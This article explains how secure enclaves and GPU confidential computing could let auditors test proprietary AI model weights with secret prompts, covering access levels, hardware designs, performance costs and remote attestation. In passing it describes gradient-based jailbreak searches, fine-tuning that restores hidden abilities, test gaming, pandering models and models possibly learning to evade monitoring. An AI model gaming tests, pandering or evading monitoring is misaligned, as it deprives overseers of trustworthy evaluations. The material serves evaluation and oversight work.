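# Secure enclaves as neutral venues for auditing AI model weights

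## What is an enclave audit, and why would anyone want one?

An enclave audit tests an AI model in a sealed part of a computer that neither the developer who owns the model nor the auditor can look into. The developer sends in the model's weights, the numbers learned in training. Anyone who copies the weights has the model. The auditor sends in test questions. A program that both sides have approved puts the questions to the model, and only a result in an agreed form comes out. The sealed part is called a secure enclave, or trusted execution environment (TEE). It uses hardware isolation and is designed to stop even the machine's owner and operating system from reading or altering its memory.

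The ordinary ways of testing a proprietary model each expose one of the parties. Auditors usually reach such a model through an API, which sends their questions to the developer's servers and returns the answers. The developer can read the questions, and if they later end up in training data, by design or by accident, the next model's score on them means little. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026), the account of a Google DeepMind pilot, cites earlier work that found strong evidence of leaked benchmark data in roughly half of 31 models, and other work that found scores were more inflated when more data had leaked and when the model was larger. A developer can promise not to log the questions, but the auditor has to take the promise on trust.

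Sending the weights to the auditor exposes the developer's secrets instead of the auditor's, and developers seldom agree to it. Trask and colleagues know of no case where an outside evaluator received a frontier model's unencrypted weights in order to protect a benchmark. They add that some high-stakes tests do involve direct access to weights, but that this access tends to go to people with close ties to the developer, such as its employees.

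### What each side keeps secret

Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025), in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation*, define the conflict precisely. Each party has information it wants to keep from the other and information it needs from the other, where "information" includes assurances and access to models and datasets. A privacy problem arises when one party needs something the other wants to keep private. When this happens in both directions, the parties have a mutual privacy problem.

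The developer's first concern is protecting the model's weights. By the paper's figure, the weights of the most advanced commercial models cost tens of millions of dollars to train, and a thief could run them without the developer's safeguards. Developers also want to hide the architecture (the number, type and size of the model's layers) because competitors could copy it. Bucknall and colleagues cite an estimate that algorithmic improvements halve the computing power needed for a given performance about every eight months. The serving code, which runs the model and selects its answers, is worth hiding for much the same reason, since developers now gain a good deal of performance from elaborate sampling methods. Details of the safety filters are sensitive because they would help an attacker get round the filters.

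An auditor's prompts lose their value once a model has trained on them. The makers of the ARC-AGI reasoning benchmark, for instance, tested OpenAI's o3 model on a "semi-private" set and held back the fully private one because they saw a risk of leakage in any commercial API. Some prompts are also hazardous. Questions about cyberattacks or biological weapons may contain information that a government wants to keep secret. Beers and Toner (2025) point out in *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies* that private auditing firms could have a commercial motive too, since they could treat their prompts as intellectual property and make a living from them.

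Scoring methods need protection even when the prompts stay hidden. Bucknall and colleagues draw a comparison with the Volkswagen emissions scandal. The cars' software recognised the official US test from steering wheel position, speed, engine running time and air pressure, and switched the emission controls accordingly. An AI developer could game a test more easily, since it usually knows when the test is taking place and controls the model throughout.

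The developer wants assurance that the auditor stays within agreed bounds and handles sensitive material securely. Watching the auditor's traffic is the easy way to get that assurance, but the developer rarely needs to read the questions themselves. Much of the case for enclaves depends on this, because a fixed program that both sides approve beforehand might provide the same assurance without anyone reading the traffic.

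Hiding the test from the developer means the developer can't help improve it. After an outside team (ARC, now METR) had tested one of its models, Anthropic wrote that it could have helped the team find more worrying behaviour had it known more about their approach. Bucknall and colleagues reply that auditors could get most of this benefit from fuller information about the model, though they would sometimes rediscover what the developer already knew. That seems right for a well-staffed auditor with months to work, but less so for a small team with a few days.

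### How much of the model an auditor sees

Keeping the questions secret does not determine how deeply the auditor may examine the model. The usual terms for depth of access come from software testing, and Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024) apply them to AI in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* as follows.

- Black-box access: the auditor chooses inputs and sees outputs, nothing else.
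- Grey-box access: the auditor also sees some internal signals, such as the probabilities the model gives to each possible next word, or some of its activations (the intermediate values it computes on the way to an answer).
- White-box access: the auditor has the full weights and internals, and can fine-tune the model, that is, train it further.

They add an in-between form, "de facto" white-box access, in which the auditor can run any procedure on the model's internals but cannot copy the weights. An enclave could in principle provide this.

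One argument against relying on black-box access is that there are far too many possible inputs to test. A finite set of queries can prove that a failure exists, but it can't prove that none does without further assumptions. With white-box access, a program can search for inputs that break the safeguards by using gradients, which measure how the output would shift with each small change to the input or the model's internals. A black-box tester has to guess. Several of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2 came from running such a search on an open model and reusing the results. Fine-tuning on a small number of harmful examples can also restore abilities that safety training had only hidden, so an auditor who can fine-tune the model can better judge the worst case.

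Casper and colleagues' clearest example concerns sycophancy, a model's tendency to pander to its user. Suppose an auditor suspects that a model answers conservatives and liberals differently. With black-box access, the auditor can only collect conversations and look for signs of different treatment. With access to the internals, the auditor could check whether any classifier can predict the user's politics from the model's internal state. If none can, this is much stronger evidence that the model does not pander in this way. They concede that methods for reading a model's internals are still imperfect.

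*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues for black-box tests because they work on any system, carry less risk than deeper access, and reflect how the system would behave in practice. The two papers disagree less than it seems, because the second calls black-box access a minimum and leaves open when an audit needs more. The access needed depends largely on what the auditor wants to claim. Black-box access is enough to report that a model gave dangerous answers to 40 of 1,000 prompts, but showing that the model cannot help anyone build a weapon requires much more, perhaps more than any current method can provide.

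Deeper access also makes the conflict over secrets worse. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues note in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) that an auditor who sees word probabilities may be able to work out details of the architecture, and that activations and gradients reveal even more.

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) reports that, as of December 2025, most evaluators had only black-box access through an API, and deeper access was rare. Time is also short. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI suggests at least 20 business days for most evaluations, but Charnock and colleagues report that Apollo Research and the UK's AI Security Institute had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5.

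The best-placed evaluators have since got more access. METR, a research organisation that tests frontier models, ran a pilot in February and March 2026 in which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave it access to their most capable internal models, including the raw text of the models' reasoning. Under the terms described in METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), any company could withdraw silently before approving the release of its information, and could redact non-public information. METR (2026) later evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol through an API, with access to the model's raw reasoning and a "railfree" version. It worked under a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI approved the published text. METR wrote that outsiders cannot tell from this kind of test whether training is merely making models better at evading monitoring, because finding out would require deep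 access to internal systems.

These arrangements let the auditor see more of the developer's secrets, but neither account describes a way to keep METR's own tasks secret from the developer. Brundage and colleagues ask for secure environments where auditors can probe a model without leaking it, and where the developer can't watch or influence the tests.

### The idea and the tools

*Beyond Privacy Trade-offs with Structured Transparency* (Trask, Bluemke and colleagues, 2020) describes the general idea behind such designs. A system has structured transparency to the extent that it enforces a rule, fixed in advance, about who may know what, when, and what they may do with the knowledge. One of the paper's examples is a bomb-sniffing dog, which can report that a bag is safe without revealing anything else about its contents. With ordinary sharing, whoever receives a copy can do as they like with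 it, and the copy usually reveals more than the recipient needs. A driving licence that proves the holder's age, for example, also shows everything else on the card. A trusted overseer could check the information on everyone's behalf, but someone would then have to supervise the overseer. The paper divides structured transparency into five parts. For an audit, they mean roughly that neither side sees the other's inputs (input privacy), nobody can work back from the result to those inputs (output privacy), each side can check where the inputs came from (input verification) and that the agreed computation ran (output verification), and neither side can change the rules alone (flow governance).

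An enclave audit relies mainly on four tools. The first is a *hash*, a short fingerprint of a file. A common hash function, SHA-256, turns any file, from a single prompt to a whole model, into 64 characters. Changing one digit anywhere in the file produces a completely different hash, and nobody knows a practical way to make two files with the same one. A developer can therefore publish a model's hash without publishing the model, and anyone who later holds the file can check that it is the same one.

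*Public-key encryption* uses a pair of keys. The owner shares the public key and keeps the private key secret. Anyone can encrypt a message with the public key, but only the private key can decrypt it. For a *digital signature*, the owner signs a message with the private key, and anyone with the public key can check who signed it and that nobody has altered it since.

An *enclave* combines these. Its chip derives a private key from secret numbers set at the factory, and the manufacturer vouches for the matching public key. The chip encrypts the enclave's memory and can sign a hash of the software inside, so a remote user can check which program will handle their data. Trask and colleagues, in the 2026 paper, illustrate this with an old puzzle about two millionaires who want to know which of them is richer without disclosing their balances. One of them starts an enclave with a short, open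 program that takes two numbers, reports which is larger and deletes both. Each millionaire checks the signed hash, submits a balance and reads the answer. An audit works the same way, except that the auditor's scoring code and the developer's serving code may be secret, so the two sides may not be able to read the whole program as the millionaires can.

### One audit in six steps

Suppose a regulator wants to know whether a new model gives dangerous help, and relies on an auditor with 1,000 secret prompts. The developer's model has one trillion weights, or parameters, which take up one terabyte at one byte each. The weights alone would need 13 chips of the kind the Google DeepMind pilot used, the Nvidia H100, which has 80 gigabytes of memory.

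The prompts are much smaller than the model. If each is 500 words, or about 3,000 bytes, all of them together take up three megabytes, less than 1/300,000 of the model's size. A single carelessly handled log file could expose the entire test, while stealing the weights would require moving a terabyte across a monitored network.

The audit then goes like this.

1. The developer and the auditor agree on the model version, the program that will run the test, and the form of the result.
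2. The host, the party with physical control of the machine, starts an enclave and loads the program.
3. Each side asks the enclave for a signed hash of its software and compares it with the hash of the program they agreed on. If the two differ, they stop.
4. The developer sends in the weights and the auditor sends in the prompts, both encrypted so that only the enclave can open them.
5. The program puts the 1,000 prompts to the model and scores the answers inside the enclave.
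6. The enclave releases the score and shuts down, and its memory keys disappear with it.

The score should come with a signature that ties it to a particular model and test. *Attestable Audits* (2025) describes a protocol in which the enclave publishes a signed statement linking the result to the hashes of the model and the audit. The regulator can check that statement without seeing either secret. Parts of the sequence have been run, first in a 2024 trial with Anthropic and the UK institute that used public stand-ins for both secrets, and then in the Google DeepMind pilot with real secrets.

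In Trask and colleagues' version, one of the two parties rents the machine from a cloud company and starts the enclave. The only extra power this gives that party is the ability to switch the enclave off. A developer in that position could halt an audit that was going badly, but the auditor would know that it had stopped.

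## How does an enclave keep secrets on someone else's machine?

On an ordinary rented server, whoever runs the machine can read everything on it. Cloud companies split each server into virtual machines, which behave like separate computers, and a program called the hypervisor divides the processor and memory among them. Anyone who controls the hypervisor can copy a customer's memory while the customer's software is running. Encrypting the disk and the network connection doesn't prevent this, because a program has to decrypt its data before working on it. In an audit, the host could copy the weights and the prompts while the model was answering.

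Enclaves protect secrets with memory encryption and with access rules that the processor enforces. Memory encryption protects data once it leaves the processor chip. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (Gu, Valdez and colleagues, 2025) describes how this works for a whole virtual machine. The processor gives the virtual machine its own temporary key, and a circuit in the memory controller encrypts data on its way to the memory chips and decrypts it on the way back. Someone who copies the contents of the memory chips gets only ciphertext.

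Access rules keep other software on the same machine out of the enclave's memory. The processor checks each access attempt and blocks any from outside the enclave, even from the operating system or the hypervisor. According to *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), a white paper by the security company Pattern Labs and the AI developer Anthropic, enclaves also disable debugging features such as breakpoints and traces, which would otherwise let an outsider watch the program run.

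Encryption alone would not stop a hostile hypervisor from changing what a program does. Without being able to read the encrypted memory, the hypervisor could still overwrite it or replace it with an older copy. For this reason, *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025) recommends AMD processors with SEV-SNP, which adds protection against such tampering to AMD's earlier memory encryption.

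### Four designs and their trusted computing bases

The main enclave designs differ in how much they seal off, and therefore in the size of the trusted computing base, which is all the hardware, firmware and software that must work correctly for the guarantees to hold.

| Design | What it isolates | Trusted computing base |
|---|---|---|
| Intel SGX | One program | Intel's processor and its microcode; the program and the libraries loaded with it |
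| AMD SEV-SNP | A whole virtual machine | AMD's processor and the firmware of its built-in security processor; everything inside the virtual machine, including its operating system |
| Intel TDX | A whole virtual machine | Intel's processor and microcode, plus an Intel software module that manages the protected machines; everything inside the virtual machine |
| AWS Nitro Enclaves | A virtual machine split off from a rented one | Amazon's Nitro hardware and hypervisor; everything inside the enclave |

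SGX has the smallest trusted computing base but is the hardest to use. An SGX program has to leave the enclave for jobs such as reading a file, and each exit slows it down. Intel's original tools also required programmers to split their software by hand into protected and unprotected parts. Chrapek, Copik and colleagues (2025), who tested SGX alongside TDX in *Confidential LLM Inference*, avoided the manual split by using Gramine, a thin layer that stands in for an operating system inside the enclave.

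TDX lets users run a standard Linux system and ordinary AI software, but they then have to trust that whole system and its background services, and set up disk encryption themselves. SEV-SNP has much the same trade-off. An audit that uses either one therefore needs a stripped-down operating system, or the two sides will have a great deal of code to check.

Nitro Enclaves are different because the customer relies on the cloud company, Amazon, for protection against Amazon itself. The customer sets aside some of a rented machine's processor cores and memory, and Amazon's hardware and hypervisor keep everyone else out, including the customer's own administrators. Amazon designed the Nitro system to give its staff no access and guarantees this in its service terms. A third party has checked the design, but Pattern Labs and Anthropic note that outsiders can find such controls hard to verify. This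 arrangement might satisfy two companies that both trust Amazon, but it would be a poor way to audit one of Amazon's own models.

Processor-only enclaves are too slow for the largest models. When Chrapek and colleagues ran Llama2 70B under TDX, the model didn't fit in the memory attached to one processor. It ran across two, but missed their target of 200 milliseconds per word, roughly human reading speed. SGX did worse across two processors, with overheads of up to 230%. A frontier model is many times larger, so an audit needs GPUs, the chips that do most of the arithmetic in modern AI.

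NVIDIA's confidential mode narrows the choice of design because it requires a processor with TDX or AMD's SEV, so the weights start out in a confidential virtual machine. For accelerators with no confidential mode, Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe attaching the chip to the enclave and letting hardware block everyone else's access to it. The data then travels to the chip unencrypted, and they warn that the approach "is not airtight".

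### Getting the weights onto the GPU

A GPU is a separate device, connected to the main processor by a link called PCIe that the host could tap or tamper with. The H100, from NVIDIA's Hopper generation, was the company's first GPU with a confidential mode. Much of that mode is proprietary, so Gu and colleagues reconstructed it from NVIDIA's patents, its open-source drivers and the messages passing between the parts.

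1. The GPU starts and checks NVIDIA's signature on its firmware before running it.
2. The NVIDIA driver inside the confidential virtual machine agrees on a shared secret with a small control processor on the GPU. From this secret the two sides derive a set of keys for different kinds of traffic. Gu and colleagues list 44 keys, 32 of them for copying data in bulk.
3. The GPU raises a firewall that cuts the host off from the protected part of its memory and from most of its control registers, the settings through which a host normally manages a GPU.
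4. The virtual machine checks a signed report that the GPU is genuine and runs the expected firmware. Only then does it open the GPU for work.

To test the firewall, the researchers scanned all of the roughly 4.2 million register positions a host can address. With confidential mode on, 99.78% returned zero. Another 1,042 still returned values, and no public documentation explains what all of these are for. The researchers asked NVIDIA why those registers need to stay visible.

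Devices such as GPUs normally read a computer's memory directly, but the processor blocks all devices from the virtual machine's private memory because the host might control any of them. The virtual machine therefore encrypts each chunk of data with a session key and copies it to a staging area in ordinary memory, called a bounce buffer. The GPU fetches the chunk, checks that nobody has altered it, and decrypts it into its own protected memory. Answers return by the same route. The host can read the bounce buffer, but the weights and prompts in it are encrypted.

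The host can still learn something from the encrypted traffic. Gu and colleagues found that the driver encrypts the content of its commands to the GPU but leaves much of the accompanying metadata readable, so a host can see when calls happen and might reorder or drop some. They also found that the timing of larger transfers reveals their approximate size. Neither leak exposes a prompt.

The weights are no longer encrypted once inside an H100, because the GPU has to compute on plain data. They are also unencrypted in its main memory, a stack of chips in the same package as the processor. The firewall keeps software out. Physical protection depends on how hard it is to open the package and probe the connections without destroying them.

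It is unclear whether the next generation, Blackwell, changes this. Chrapek and colleagues write that the B100 encrypts its memory. NVIDIA's release notes for its trusted computing software (2025) mention encrypted GPU memory for the RTX PRO 6000, a Blackwell card with separate memory chips, but not for the B200 that data centres use for large models. Before deciding to send weights to a B200, a developer should ask NVIDIA whether the GPU encrypts its memory.

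### From one GPU to a rack

The trillion-weight model in the earlier example takes up a terabyte, far more than any single GPU can hold. The GPUs that share the model exchange intermediate results at every layer, usually over NVLink, NVIDIA's fast connection between GPUs. Those results depend on the prompts, so a leak on this link could expose the auditor's secrets as well as the developer's.

On Hopper, a mode called Protected PCIe places eight H100 or H200 GPUs, and the four switches that connect them, inside one confidential virtual machine. Traffic to and from the main processor stays encrypted, but traffic between the GPUs over NVLink doesn't. NVIDIA says it removed NVLink encryption in this mode to improve performance. Someone who opened the server and had the right equipment might be able to read the unencrypted traffic.

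Blackwell GPUs can encrypt NVLink in hardware, but in August 2025 NVIDIA's software still limited each confidential virtual machine to a single B200, a restriction the company called temporary. By June 2026, Asad and Grunseid were running models across eight B200s with the links encrypted (*Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, 2026). Each GPU had about 183 gigabytes of usable memory, for a total of about 1,464 gigabytes. One server could therefore hold the terabyte of weights, which eight H100s could not, and have more than 400 gigabytes left for working data.

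NVIDIA's newer Vera Rubin NVL72 extends the protected area to a whole rack. According to VentureBeat, it encrypts every connection across 72 GPUs and 36 main processors. NVIDIA claims in *Confidential AI Solutions* that the system runs at close to unencrypted speed. These are a vendor's claims, whereas Asad and Grunseid's measurements cover a single server.

For now, a model that needs several servers is much harder to audit this way than one that fits in a single server. Large AI systems normally let a network card read GPU memory directly, but confidential mode blocks this on both Hopper and Blackwell, so the data has to go through the main processor and the staging area at each end. Chrapek and colleagues cite a limit of 3 gigabytes a second for this route on H100 systems, compared with 40 without confidential mode. A newer standard, TDISP, would remove the need for the staging area by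 letting a virtual machine admit a GPU or network card as a trusted device. Both the processor and the device must support it, and Asad and Grunseid write that this support was not yet shipping on their system.

### What confidential mode costs

Published measurements of the slowdown range from almost nothing to nearly 40%. Besides the two teams already mentioned, Wang, Waqas and Smith tested a rented Google Cloud machine for Anonym, part of Mozilla, in *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (2026). The table gives the loss of throughput, which is how many fewer tokens (words or pieces of words) the system produced per second in confidential mode. The load is either the batch size (the number of prompts in progress at once) or the rate at which requests arrived.

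| Hardware | Model | Load | Throughput lost | Measured by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One H100 | Llama2 7B | Various batch and input sizes | 4.4–7.5% | Chrapek and colleagues |
| One H100 | Mistral-7B | 10 requests a second | 15.0% | Wang and colleagues |
| One H100 | Qwen3-30B-A3B | 5 requests a second | 17.5% | Wang and colleagues |
| One B200, standard software | Qwen3-8B | 16–64 at once | 34–39% | Asad and Grunseid |
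| One B200, modified software | Qwen2.5-72B | 1–32 at once | Under 1% | Asad and Grunseid |
| Four B200s, modified software | MiniMax-M2.7 (229 billion weights) | 32 at once | 1.5% | Asad and Grunseid |
| Eight B200s, modified software | MiniMax-M2.7 | 32 at once | 2.8–3.6% | Asad and Grunseid |

Wang and colleagues report losses of 17.7% and 21.1%, but these are percentages of the slower, confidential speed, while the table uses percentages of the normal speed. They didn't trace the cause, so it is unclear why their H100 lost more than Chrapek and colleagues' did. Asad and Grunseid made the cleanest comparison, switching confidential mode on and off on the same machine. But they work for Confidential.ai, a company that may well have an interest in reporting low losses, and their best results needed software changes that were not yet standard.

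Their measurements also explain the spread. A GPU in confidential mode does arithmetic on data in its own memory at almost full speed. The slowdown comes when something crosses the encrypted boundary, which happens often because the main processor sends the GPU a stream of small commands for every token. On the B200, each command took about 3.5 microseconds normally and 15.7 in confidential mode. One common serving program sent about 185 commands per step, and the extra 12 microseconds on each added 2.28 milliseconds to a step that otherwise took 4.51 milliseconds. Encryption used very little of the processor's time.

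The remedy is to send fewer commands. In a synthetic test, Asad and Grunseid recorded a whole step of about 181 commands in advance and submitted it as one, which cut the slowdown from 2.4 times to 4%. With standard software, the GPU also waits after each token while the result goes back through the staging area. Moving that copy to a background task let the GPU keep working, which accounts for most of the gap between the two single-B200 rows.

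Larger batches also reduce the performance penalty, because they spread the fixed overhead of each step over more prompts. Chrapek and colleagues saw the penalty fall as batches and inputs grew, and the tests in *EnclaveX* (2026) show the same trend for Llama 3.1 8B on an H200.

Using several GPUs adds another slowdown that software can't remove. Encryption reduced the bandwidth between B200s by roughly 11 to 18%. The GPUs exchange most of their data while reading the prompt, so the overall slowdown shrinks as answers get longer. On eight B200s, Asad and Grunseid measured a performance loss of 14.4% when the model wrote 256 tokens per answer, and about 1% when it wrote 2,048. Multiple-choice tests, where the answer may be a single letter, are among the workloads that slow down most.

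Encryption slows model loading more than any other step. Asad and Grunseid measured transfer speeds of 3.5 to 10 gigabytes a second into a B200, compared with more than 50 in normal mode. At those speeds, loading a terabyte would take less than five minutes even through a single link, and an audit normally loads the model once. The delay matters more when models are swapped in and out. In *Performance of Confidential Computing GPUs*, Martínez Ibarra, Stephen and colleagues (2025) did this on one H100 and found throughput 45 to 70% higher without confidential mode, mainly because of encrypted loading. An auditor comparing many versions of a model should plan for this slowdown.

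For most audits, though, the slowdown matters little. With the largest slowdown in the table, a test that normally takes an hour would take about an hour and forty minutes. An auditor with 1,000 prompts could wait that long, although the delay would matter to a company serving millions of customers.

### What the makers do not promise

None of these designs guarantees that the enclave will keep running, since the host can always switch it off. NVIDIA's *Building a Zero-Trust Architecture for Confidential AI Factories* excludes such attacks on availability from the protections of its confidential containers design. It also excludes flaws in the application itself, and leaves customers to secure their own network connections and storage. Application flaws matter a good deal for audits because if the approved program has a bug that copies weights into its output, the hardware will still run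 the program as written.

Enclaves only partly protect against side channels, which leak information through indirect traces such as timing, cache use or power. NVIDIA disables precise GPU timers and profiling tools in confidential mode, partly to close some of these leaks. Intel and AMD leave many others to the developers of the software inside the enclave, who must make sure its timing and pattern of memory use don't depend on the secrets.

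The makers expect some physical attacks. In the threat model Gu and colleagues describe, an attacker may have physical access to the host, read its main memory and intercept traffic on the way to the GPU. The model excludes more sophisticated attacks, such as opening a chip's package to probe the memory inside, on the grounds that they are difficult and likely to destroy the chip. Intel and AMD also exclude most tampering with a running machine, including devices fitted between the processor and its memory. These exclusions may be reasonable for ordinary cloud customers, whose data would seldom be worth the effort of stealing. But a frontier model's weights are worth so much more than the hardware that a thief could afford to ruin quite a few chips to get them.

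## How does attestation prove what is running?

All of these protections work only if the machine is a real enclave running the agreed program. As Bursell explains in *Security for AI with Confidential Computing*, someone who doesn't trust the host not to interfere with a program has no reason to believe the host's claim that the program is in an enclave. Remote attestation replaces that claim with a report that the hardware signs.

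*RFC 9334*, by Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues, sets out the standard vocabulary for attestation and defines three main roles. They wrote it for the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops internet standards.

- The attester produces evidence about itself. In an audit, this is the machine with the enclave.
- The verifier checks the evidence against a policy and gives a verdict.
- The relying party acts on the verdict. The developer and the auditor both have this role, because each must decide whether to send in a secret.

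The verifier relies on an endorser, usually the chip maker, to vouch for the hardware's signing key, and on a reference value provider to supply the measurements to expect. One organisation can hold several roles. In one of the document's examples, a manufacturer releases a machine learning model, or the key to an encrypted one, only to a device that has passed attestation.

### Measuring the software

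A measurement is a hash of everything the enclave has loaded. The machine builds it up one component at a time:

Mᵢ = H(Mᵢ₋₁ || H(componentᵢ))

H is a hash function, and || means joining two values end to end. The starting value, M₀, is all zeros. If the enclave loads firmware, then an operating system, then the audit program, the steps are:

- M₁ = H(M₀ || H(firmware))
- M₂ = H(M₁ || H(operating system))
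- M₃ = H(M₂ || H(audit program))

If the host changes one line of the operating system, the operating system's hash changes, so M₂ changes, and so does M₃, even though the audit program is the same. The host has no practical way to find another input that brings the chain back to the expected value. Loading the same components in a different order also changes the result.

Each stage measures the next before starting it, so a tampered operating system's measurement is already in the chain by the time it runs. The operating system can add measurements, but it can't remove its own. Nothing measures the first stage, so the manufacturer has to vouch for it.

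The verifier can't tell from a wrong final value which component changed, so the machine can keep a log of each component's hash. The verifier recomputes the chain from the log and compares the result with the signed value.

Real designs differ in how much they measure. *Proof of Cloud* (Rezabek, Kilbourn et al., 2025) lists the registers where Intel TDX stores its measurements of a confidential virtual machine.

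| TDX register | What it covers |
|---|---|
| MRTD | The virtual machine's firmware |
| RTMR[0] | The firmware's data and settings |
| RTMR[1] | The operating system's kernel and its start-up options |
| RTMR[2] | Applications |
| RTMR[3] | Reserved |

AMD SEV-SNP measures the launch image but has no equivalent of the RTMRs, which record what loads later. On an AMD machine, the two sides would need to either put everything they want to verify in the launch image or have software in that image check whatever loads later.

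### What the hardware signs

A measurement alone does not prove what is running, because the host could copy the expected value from a list. The hardware therefore signs the measurement together with the hash of the enclave's public key and a challenge, a random number that the developer or auditor picks for this check alone. The enclave makes a new key pair when it starts, and the private key never leaves the enclave.

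A TDX report has a 64-byte field that the enclave can fill with any data, which is enough for one hash covering both the challenge and the public key. The report also includes security settings, such as whether debugging is off, and the version of the enclave's trusted software.

If the report had no measurement, the host could start a genuine enclave with an altered audit program that writes the weights to an ordinary disk. The hardware would still sign the developer's challenge and the enclave's real public key, so the developer would send the weights to the altered program.

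The challenge stops the host from reusing an old report. Suppose the host saved a report in March and later used a software flaw to copy that enclave's private key. In September it could show the developer the March report, which still has a valid signature and the right measurement, and use the copied key to decrypt whatever the developer sent. A report that contains a number the developer has just picked can't date from March. Birkholz and colleagues caution that the challenge dates only the signature, and that the machine may have taken the measurement days earlier, when it started.

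If the report didn't contain a hash of the enclave's public key, the host could steal the weights without the developer noticing. It would pass the developer's challenge to a genuine enclave, then return the enclave's report with the host's own public key. The developer would encrypt the weights with that key, and the host would decrypt them, keep a copy, and forward the weights to the real enclave so that the audit ran normally. *Session Attestation for Unmodified TLS Services in Confidential Virtual Machines* (2026) calls this an endpoint-substitution relay. It cites earlier work that found concrete failures of this kind in protocols combining attestation with TLS, the encryption that secures most web traffic. Including the hash in the report lets the developer see that the host's key doesn't match.

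### Following the signature to the chip maker

The verifier also needs to know that the signing key belongs to a genuine chip. On a TDX machine, the chain runs as follows.

1. The processor collects the measurements and the enclave's 64 bytes into a local report. According to *PAL*M* (2026), it protects the report with a code computed from a secret key, which an outsider has no way to check.
2. A small Intel enclave, the quoting enclave, turns this into a report that outsiders can check by signing it with an attestation key.
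3. A second Intel enclave certifies the attestation key. It does so with a key derived from secrets in that particular processor and from the security level of its firmware.
4. Intel issues a certificate for the processor's key, which leads back to Intel's root certificate.

The verifier works backwards from the report to the root, checking whether Intel has revoked any certificate. Because the firmware's security level goes into the key at step 3, a machine with old firmware can't simply claim to have the new version.

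NVIDIA burns a unique identity key into each GPU during manufacturing, and Gu and colleagues found evidence that only one security processor on the chip can use it. The GPU signs its reports with a separate attestation key, which the identity key helps to certify. *EnclaveX* describes how the verifier checks the certificates, reads the driver and firmware versions in the report, downloads NVIDIA's reference values for those versions, and compares them with the reported measurements. The two sides can agree on the expected measurement of their own audit program, but they depend on NVIDIA's reference values for the GPU's firmware.

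The verifier also needs a safe source for the root keys. Secret Network's *Trust Model* documentation describes a verification tool with Intel's and AMD's root keys built in. NVIDIA does not publish the root certificate for its online attestation service, so the tool fetches that service's signing keys over an ordinary secure web connection. Anyone who could impersonate NVIDIA's site to the tool could therefore fake a GPU verdict.

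### Tying the GPUs to the processor

An audit of the trillion-weight model on eight B200s needs nine reports, one for the confidential virtual machine and one for each GPU. Nine valid signatures show that the nine parts are genuine, but not that they are in the same machine. A dishonest host could connect the virtual machine to a GPU with confidential mode switched off and send the verifier a report from a protected GPU in another building. The weights would then be in memory that the host can read.

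*RFC 9334* describes a machine made of several attesters as a composite device. One of them, the lead attester, collects evidence from the others and passes it on. In an audit, the main processor is the lead attester. *C8s* (2026), a design for running confidential programs across many servers, combines the GPU's evidence with the processor's in one report. *Decentralized Compute on Untrusted Hardware Using Intel TDX and Encrypted CVMs* (2026) describes a tighter link, in which the virtual machine places the GPU report in the user-data field of the TDX report before the processor signs it. The field has only 64 bytes, so it presumably holds a hash of the GPU report. That hash would also have to cover the challenge and the public key.

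The signature then shows that the virtual machine received those GPU reports, but not that the weights will go to the same GPUs. To ensure that they do, the software in the virtual machine has to check that each GPU that signed a report is also the one at the other end of the encrypted session, and refuse to send data if it isn't. This software is part of the measurement, so the developer and the auditor can confirm that it includes the check.

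A similar problem arises when one enclave runs the program and another produces the report, because the host can forward the request to a different genuine machine. *PRA-TLS* (2026) handles this with a key that both enclaves derive from the machine they run on. The reporting enclave encrypts the challenge with this key, and the program's enclave tries to decrypt it. If the enclaves are on different machines, their keys differ and decryption fails.

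### Releasing the keys

The developer can encrypt the terabyte of weights with a 32-byte key and store the encrypted copy on the audit machine beforehand, so it doesn't need to send the weights during the check. The host can't read the copy without the key. Red Hat's *Enhancing AI inference security with confidential computing* (2025) describes this arrangement, with the model owner and the data owner each checking the enclave for themselves. The auditor can do the same with the three-megabyte file of prompts. Once both files are in place, the keys are released as follows.

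1. The developer and the auditor each send the enclave a challenge.
2. The enclave returns its public key and a signed report that covers both challenges, the public key and the GPU reports.
3. Each side checks the certificates, the firmware versions, the measurements, its own challenge and the hash of the public key. The two also compare the public keys they received, to make sure they are dealing with the same enclave.
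4. The developer encrypts its 32-byte key with the enclave's public key and sends it in. The auditor does the same with the key to the prompts.
5. The enclave uses its private key to recover both keys, decrypts the weights and the prompts, and starts the test.

If either side's check fails, that side withholds its key and the audit stops. The host handles every message and both encrypted files, but it never has a key it can use to decrypt them.

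### Who runs the verifier

Checking all this takes more expertise than most relying parties have. Birkholz, Fossati and colleagues (2026) write in *Concise Reference Integrity Manifest* that it is unrealistic to expect every relying party to appraise the evidence, and that relying parties typically leave the job to a verifier. Chip makers and cloud companies offer this service; NVIDIA, for example, offers it for its GPUs. A third party or the auditor can also run a verifier. Bursell points to Veraison, an open-source project for building verifiers.

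*RFC 9334* describes two ways for the verdict to reach the relying party. In the background-check model, the relying party receives the machine's evidence and forwards it to the verifier. This suits the developer and the auditor, who need a fresh verdict before they release a key. In the passport model, the machine obtains a signed verdict and can show it to several parties later. A regulator reading the audit result weeks afterwards could use this model, because the regulator has no secret to send in and mainly needs to know what was running during the audit.

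A developer can use its own verifier to protect its weights, but the auditor shouldn't rely on that verifier. The developer can't forge the chip maker's signature, but it could change the verifier's policy to accept an altered program that logs every prompt. The hardware's report would show the wrong measurement, but the verifier would still return a pass. The same conflict arises when the verifier belongs to the developer's cloud business, as it could at Google, which both develops models and sells cloud computing.

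The auditor can avoid the problem by demanding the raw report and checking it with software it chooses. The auditor then does not need the developer's verdict, but still depends on the chip makers' certificates. A small auditor might prefer to use an independent verifier, and could ask it to prove through attestation which software it runs before accepting its verdicts.

### The Weight Custody Manifest

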